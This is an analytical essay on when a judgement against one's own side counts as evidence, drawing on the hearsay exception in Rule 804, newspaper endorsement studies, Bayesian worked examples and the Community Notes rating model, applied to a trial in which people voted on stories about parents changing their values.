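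Jack's yes, like the hawk's "don't", is a judgement against his own side. But it is weaker evidence, because the hawk in the example never opposes a good operation, whereas people sometimes criticise their own side when it is right. The hawk also knows about military operations, while Jack may know curiosity only from a card and a short story.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

American courts have a similar rule for hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. They generally exclude hearsay, but *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against the speaker's interest if the speaker can't or won't testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee that proposed the rule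 assumed that people don't make such statements "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

When deciding whether a statement went against the speaker's interest, judges used to count only damage to money or property. The modern rule also covers the risk of prosecution. New Jersey's version also covers a person's "social interest", which is closest to what a Republican risks by praising a Democrat's value in front of other Republicans.

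The exception mainly guards against lying. A man who admits that he was carrying cocaine usually knows whether he was, but Jack can sincerely believe that the narrator became wiser and still be wrong because a well-written story misled him.

In *Williamson v. United States*, the Supreme Court limited the exception to remarks that incriminate the speaker. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted that he was transporting the drugs but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. He refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so a federal agent repeated his statements to the jury. O'Connor (1994) explained that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", and added that Harris might have expected a shorter sentence if he blamed somebody more important.

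Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said. Police had caught him with the drugs, so his confession added little to the evidence against him and let him shift the blame.

Some apparent concessions in politics involve just as little sacrifice. A Republican who tells a mixed audience that Democrats are right about recycling may be hoping for a better hearing on taxes. According to the appendix to the trial's paper, participants endorsed the winning value after learning that others had judged their own less wise. If so, their position was a little like Harris's, because they had already lost the vote and gave up nothing more by agreeing with the result.

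### When a newspaper endorses the other candidate

Voters seem to make a similar allowance for newspapers' political leanings. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. They reasoned that a left-leaning paper's support for the Democrat gives readers little information, because the paper would probably have supported him anyway.

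*Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008), the working-paper version, describes the method. A national survey had asked hundreds of people a day how they would vote and which newspaper they read most often. Knight and Chiang used the answers of 32,014 people, 12% of whom were surveyed after their newspaper published its endorsement, so they could compare each newspaper's readers before and after. They also estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, given its owner and its readers' voting intentions. The estimate was 90% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*.

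In 2000 the *New York Times* endorsed Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsed George W. Bush. The economists estimate that each paper persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. Among the 20 largest papers, the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* had the most influence, each persuading about 3% of its readers. The *Denver Post* endorsed Gore although it had only a 35% chance of doing so, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* endorsed Bush although it had a 58% chance of endorsing Gore (Brown University, 2011).

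In Knight and Chiang's model, a paper that is nine times as likely to endorse the Democrat as the Republican has nine times as much influence when it endorses the Republican. If the *New York Times* had endorsed Bush, for example, its endorsement would have had nine times the influence of the one it gave Gore. Over many elections, the effects of a paper's rare strong endorsements and its frequent weak ones cancel out, so it can't systematically help its favourite party as long as readers allow for its leaning. The data fit this, as endorsements had no detectable effect of their own once the economists had taken credibility into account.

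The evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. The 3% figures are calculated from the model, not from a count of readers who switched. When Knight and Chiang analysed the two elections separately, they could distinguish the effect from zero only in 2004, but both of the surprising endorsements come from 2000. The effect also became statistically insignificant when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from everyone in its area instead of from its readers. And they measured how voters respond to a surprising endorsement, not whether the newspaper had picked the better candidate.

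### What one vote is worth

The same reasoning applies to a vote on a transition story. Suppose that, before anybody votes, there is a 50% chance that curiosity (B) is wiser than discipline (A) for the boy who won't do his homework. The percentages in the table all follow from invented assumptions about how people vote.

| Voter | Says yes if B is wiser | Says yes if B isn't wiser | Chance that B is wiser after a yes | Chance that B is wiser after a no |
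|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds A | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Holds B | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Holds A, in a group where 40% always say yes | 70% | 46% | 60% | 36% |

If B is wiser in 100 cases and not in another 100, someone who holds A says B is wiser in 50 of the first 100 and 10 of the second. They are right in 50 of those 60 cases, which is the 83%. Someone who holds B says B is wiser in 95 of the first 100 and 80 of the second, so they are right in 95 of 175 cases, or 54%.

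Irene's yes therefore changes little, but a no from her would lower the chance that curiosity is wiser from 50% to 20%, because people who hold that value rarely say no when it really is wiser.

Jack's yes is strong evidence because it is five times as likely when B is wiser as when it isn't. Being surprising isn't enough. If 2% of people who hold A said yes whichever value was wiser, perhaps because they pressed the wrong button, each of those votes would be very surprising but would provide no evidence. The conclusion also depends on the starting point. Someone who thought that curiosity had only a 20% chance of being wiser would move to 56% after Jack's yes, which is still not a firm conclusion.

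The calculation also complicates the argument from endorsements. Jack's vote is strong evidence for curiosity only if people who hold A are generally reluctant to approve of B, so anyone who relies on that reluctance can't also cite the vote as proof that such people don't favour their own value. Jack himself may well have been impartial, in that he would have given the same answer if he had lived by curiosity. But half of the people who hold A say no even when B is wiser, and most of those who say no would have said yes if they had held B.

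The third row adds people who say yes to every story, whether out of politeness, haste or a wish to seem open-minded. If they make up 40% of those who hold A, the chance of a yes is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 when B is wiser, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 when it isn't. A yes now raises the chance that B is wiser only to 60%. Of the 116 yes votes in the 200 imaginary cases, 80 (69%) would come from people who say yes to every story.

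Even a few people who always say yes make a yes much weaker evidence. If they are only 10% of those who hold A, the figure falls from 83% to 74%. A no remains just as strong evidence as before, because these people never say no.

### Ten votes on one story

If one vote against a voter's own value raises the chance to 83%, a few more should make us nearly certain. Two would multiply the odds by 5 × 5 = 25 and bring the chance to 96%. This would be the strongest argument for the trial's third values, because a Republican and a Democrat who each judged value C wiser than their own would both be voting against their own values. If a Democrat instead endorsed a Republican's value and the Republican simply agreed, their two votes would bring the chance to only 86%.

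However, the researchers found their pairs by searching for yes votes. Suppose ten people hold A, and three say yes and seven say no. Counting only the yes votes gives a 99% chance that B is wiser, but counting all ten votes gives 67%. The institute's October 2023 report doesn't give how many people rejected a third value, so readers can't make this correction.

Multiplying the odds also assumes the votes are independent, meaning that once we know which value is wiser, one person's vote doesn't help us predict another's. But everyone who judged a transition in the trial read a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a gain. Suppose one story in ten is so well written that everybody votes yes, whether or not B is wiser, and that people vote on the other nine as in the first row of the table.

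| People who hold A and vote | All say yes: chance that B is wiser if the votes are independent | All say yes: chance that B is wiser if one story in ten persuades everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 74% |
| 3 | 99% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 50% |

Ten out of ten votes would practically settle the question if the votes were independent, but they are almost no evidence with a shared story, because ten people who lean towards discipline would hardly ever agree unless the story was one of the irresistible ones. An even split would be far better evidence, raising the chance to 99%, since an irresistible story can't produce five no votes.

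The assumption is crude, because it may be easier to write an irresistible story when B really is wiser. If such stories were twice as common in that case, ten yes votes out of ten would raise the chance that B is wiser to 67%. More voters would never raise it much further, because they would all be reacting to the same text.

Varying the text would solve this. If ten people each read a different story about the same transition, and the quality of each story was independent of the others, ten yes votes would again be overwhelming evidence. Ten stories by GPT-4 would probably have some flaws or strengths in common, so it would be better to have several people write them, including some who prefer discipline.

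### A known leaning, a cost and independence

A judgement against one's own side carries more weight when we know which way the judge leans, when the judge loses something by making it, and when it doesn't share a source of error with the other judgements. A *New York Times* endorsement of a Republican would meet the first two conditions well, because readers know the paper's politics from its past endorsements and many of them would be upset.

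In the trial, a participant's leaning had to be inferred from a card from a short interview, and many people with a discipline card may have valued curiosity all along. If half of them did, and voted like people who hold B, a yes from someone with a discipline card would raise the chance that B is wiser to 62% instead of 83%. If 40% of the whole group also said yes to everything, the chance would be 55%, about the same as after a yes from someone who openly favours curiosity.

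Participants risked nothing with their votes, because they judged a fictional parent in private and their families and parties would never hear about it. Risk matters because it discourages people who would otherwise say yes to anything. Suppose voters had to defend their verdicts in front of friends who share their value. Only 20% of those who hold A might then say yes when B is wiser, and 1% when it isn't. A yes would then raise the chance that B is wiser to 95%.

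However, in this example the cost also deters 30 of the 50 people in every 100 who would otherwise have said yes to a real gain. Privacy helps people who see merit in the other side's value but are afraid to admit it, which is one reason elections use secret ballots. Experimenters therefore have to choose between many honest votes that are hard to tell from careless ones and fewer but more convincing votes.

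A judgement against one's own side can also benefit the person who makes it. If people admire open-mindedness, as the experiment on compromise suggested, someone who endorses another group's value thinks a little better of themselves for it. Their vote then resembles the part of Harris's confession that blamed somebody else, since it sounds like an admission but serves the speaker.

Researchers could give parents something small at stake without holding a public debate. After the vote, they could offer each parent two versions of a homework assistant for their own child, one built around discipline and the other around curiosity, and let them use their choice for a month. Jack would be risking a month of his son's homework on his verdict. If he said that curiosity was wiser but still asked for the discipline version, he might be like George, who thinks his sister is the wiser parent but keeps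 his own timetable, or he might never have meant his yes.

The trial's verdicts were more independent in one respect, because participants voted separately without seeing each other's verdicts first. But the shared stories could still have misled them all in the same way.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, a system for correcting posts on the social network X, relies on approval across political camps, and outsiders can check its results. It began as Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was called Twitter. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful.

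Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", and outside researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse this. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a team at Twitter, replaced the rule with a model that predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

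The overall mean reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for people who rate more generously than average. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a scale, and their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the remaining approval, and it is the note's score.

The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without being given their politics. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up on the same side of the scale. It also penalises large note terms more than large viewpoints, so approval raises a note's score only when a shared viewpoint doesn't account for it.

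In an invented example, two raters, Ann and Ben, have viewpoints of −0.8 and +0.8. Neither is unusually generous, and the overall mean is 0.5. One note, which gives a correction and links to official figures, has a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0. The other, which mocks a politician whom Ben dislikes, has a note term of 0 and a viewpoint of +0.5.

| Note | Ann's predicted rating | Ben's predicted rating | Average from one Ann and nine Bens | Score |
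|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Mocking note | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 |

If people like Ben outnumber people like Ann nine to one, the mocking note has the higher average but the lower score, because the viewpoints fully account for Ben's enthusiasm.

The rater term adjusts for people who mark nearly everything as helpful. If Cara is one of them, her rater term might be 0.4. The model then predicts 0.9 for any average note with no leaning, so her approval adds very little to the note's score.

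Raters do behave like partisans. Wojcik and colleagues report that Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, who studied Birdwatch in 2022, found that contributors tend to rate content written from the opposing political perspective and leave their own side's alone. People who go looking for opponents' mistakes are a good source of judgements against their own side, since they are probably reluctant to rate an opponent's note "helpful". But their "unhelpful" ratings are weaker evidence, and notes from their own side don't get scrutiny from the people most likely to understand them.

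Wojcik and colleagues tested the quality of the notes that passed by showing randomly chosen notes to representative samples of Twitter users. The ones that their model had selected struck people of differing politics as helpful. The notes also made readers less likely to agree with the claims in potentially misleading posts, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. In a separate test on the live site, people who saw a note were significantly less likely to share the post.

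These results are encouraging, but the team was evaluating its employer's product. Moreover, if readers believed a note that falsely "corrected" a true post, their agreement with the post would fall too. The team's main measure therefore tests how well notes persuade, and it tests accuracy only where someone has independently established that the post was wrong.

Other research that Wojcik and colleagues cite addresses accuracy more directly. In one study, headline ratings from small, politically balanced groups of paid raters predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. In other studies, people on both sides largely agreed about which news sources were good, even when they knew that their ratings might affect what appeared in people's feeds. These raters had a reason to favour their own side's outlets, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement among people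 with nothing at stake. But in some studies, even well-informed crowds did worse than professional fact-checkers.

X later made raters less independent. Since September 2022, people's right to keep rating and writing notes has depended partly on how often their past ratings matched the final outcome. This rule discourages careless and malicious raters, but it also gives everyone a reason to guess what others will approve of. An honest rater who points out a flaw that both camps have missed will lose standing for it.

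### Moral questions without a fact-check

Researchers could apply the scoring model to transition stories almost unchanged, with arrows in place of notes and "yes" in place of "helpful". The model would discount people who say yes to everything and give a low score to an arrow that only one camp supported. It wouldn't need party labels, which would help if the camps that matter for homework are strict and easy-going parents instead of Republicans and Democrats.

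Telling a generous judge from one who agreed with every story would take far more votes from each person. Participants in the trial judged only three stories, which is too few. In the first 45 weeks of Birdwatch, by comparison, 7,544 people gave about 160,000 ratings, or roughly 21 each. Each participant would have to judge perhaps 20 stories, some of them reversed, which would take much longer than the trial's 15 minutes.

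Values lack the outside check that notes have. When both camps approve of a note about unemployment figures, anybody can look up the figures. After enough notes, researchers can estimate how often people approve of their opponents' true notes and how often they approve of false ones. These estimates could replace the invented probabilities in the first two columns of the table. Filling in those columns for values would require a list of transitions that we already know to be gains or losses in wisdom.

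Researchers could test judges on a short list of easy cases. Nearly everyone would agree that a man who used to judge people by their accents and now listens to what they say has become wiser, and that a woman who used to keep her promises and now keeps only the convenient ones hasn't. Judges who got these wrong would be careless or confused. But a judge who got them all right might still do no better than chance on abortion, where neither side accepts the other's answers. The answers to the easy cases would also rest on consensus, which can be wrong even when people are confident in it, as the Greek fathers would have been when they agreed about which infants to raise.

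Researchers could also test the votes by following people who actually make a transition and checking whether they still need the old value a year later. If people mostly kept the new value after transitions that opponents had endorsed, and mostly went back after those that only supporters had endorsed, we would know only that a vote against one's own value helps predict what people need.

Approval from both sides is also likely to be better evidence about facts than about values. Two camps that make opposite mistakes about unemployment have little reason to agree on a false figure, so a figure both accept is probably right. Camps that disagree about abortion may agree on a value because it's wise, but they also grew up in the same country, absorbed much of the same advice about children, and read the same story in the trial. Any of these could lead them to agree on a value that isn't wise,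 and recruiting more Republicans and Democrats wouldn't change that.

Courts face a milder version of this problem when they hear about a confession by someone who isn't there to be questioned. The committee note to an amended version of *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* requires judges in criminal cases to consider any evidence that supports or undermines the confession, along with its timing, its spontaneity and the speaker's likely motives. For a moral judgement, the closest equivalent is the reasons the person gives. Suppose Jack says that his son finishes his homework every night but can't remember any of it by the weekend, and that he now thinks discipline was getting the pages filled without teaching the boy anything. Other parents who live by discipline can check whether the same is true in their own homes without knowing whether Jack was impartial. If their children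 remember the work well, his yes should count for less.
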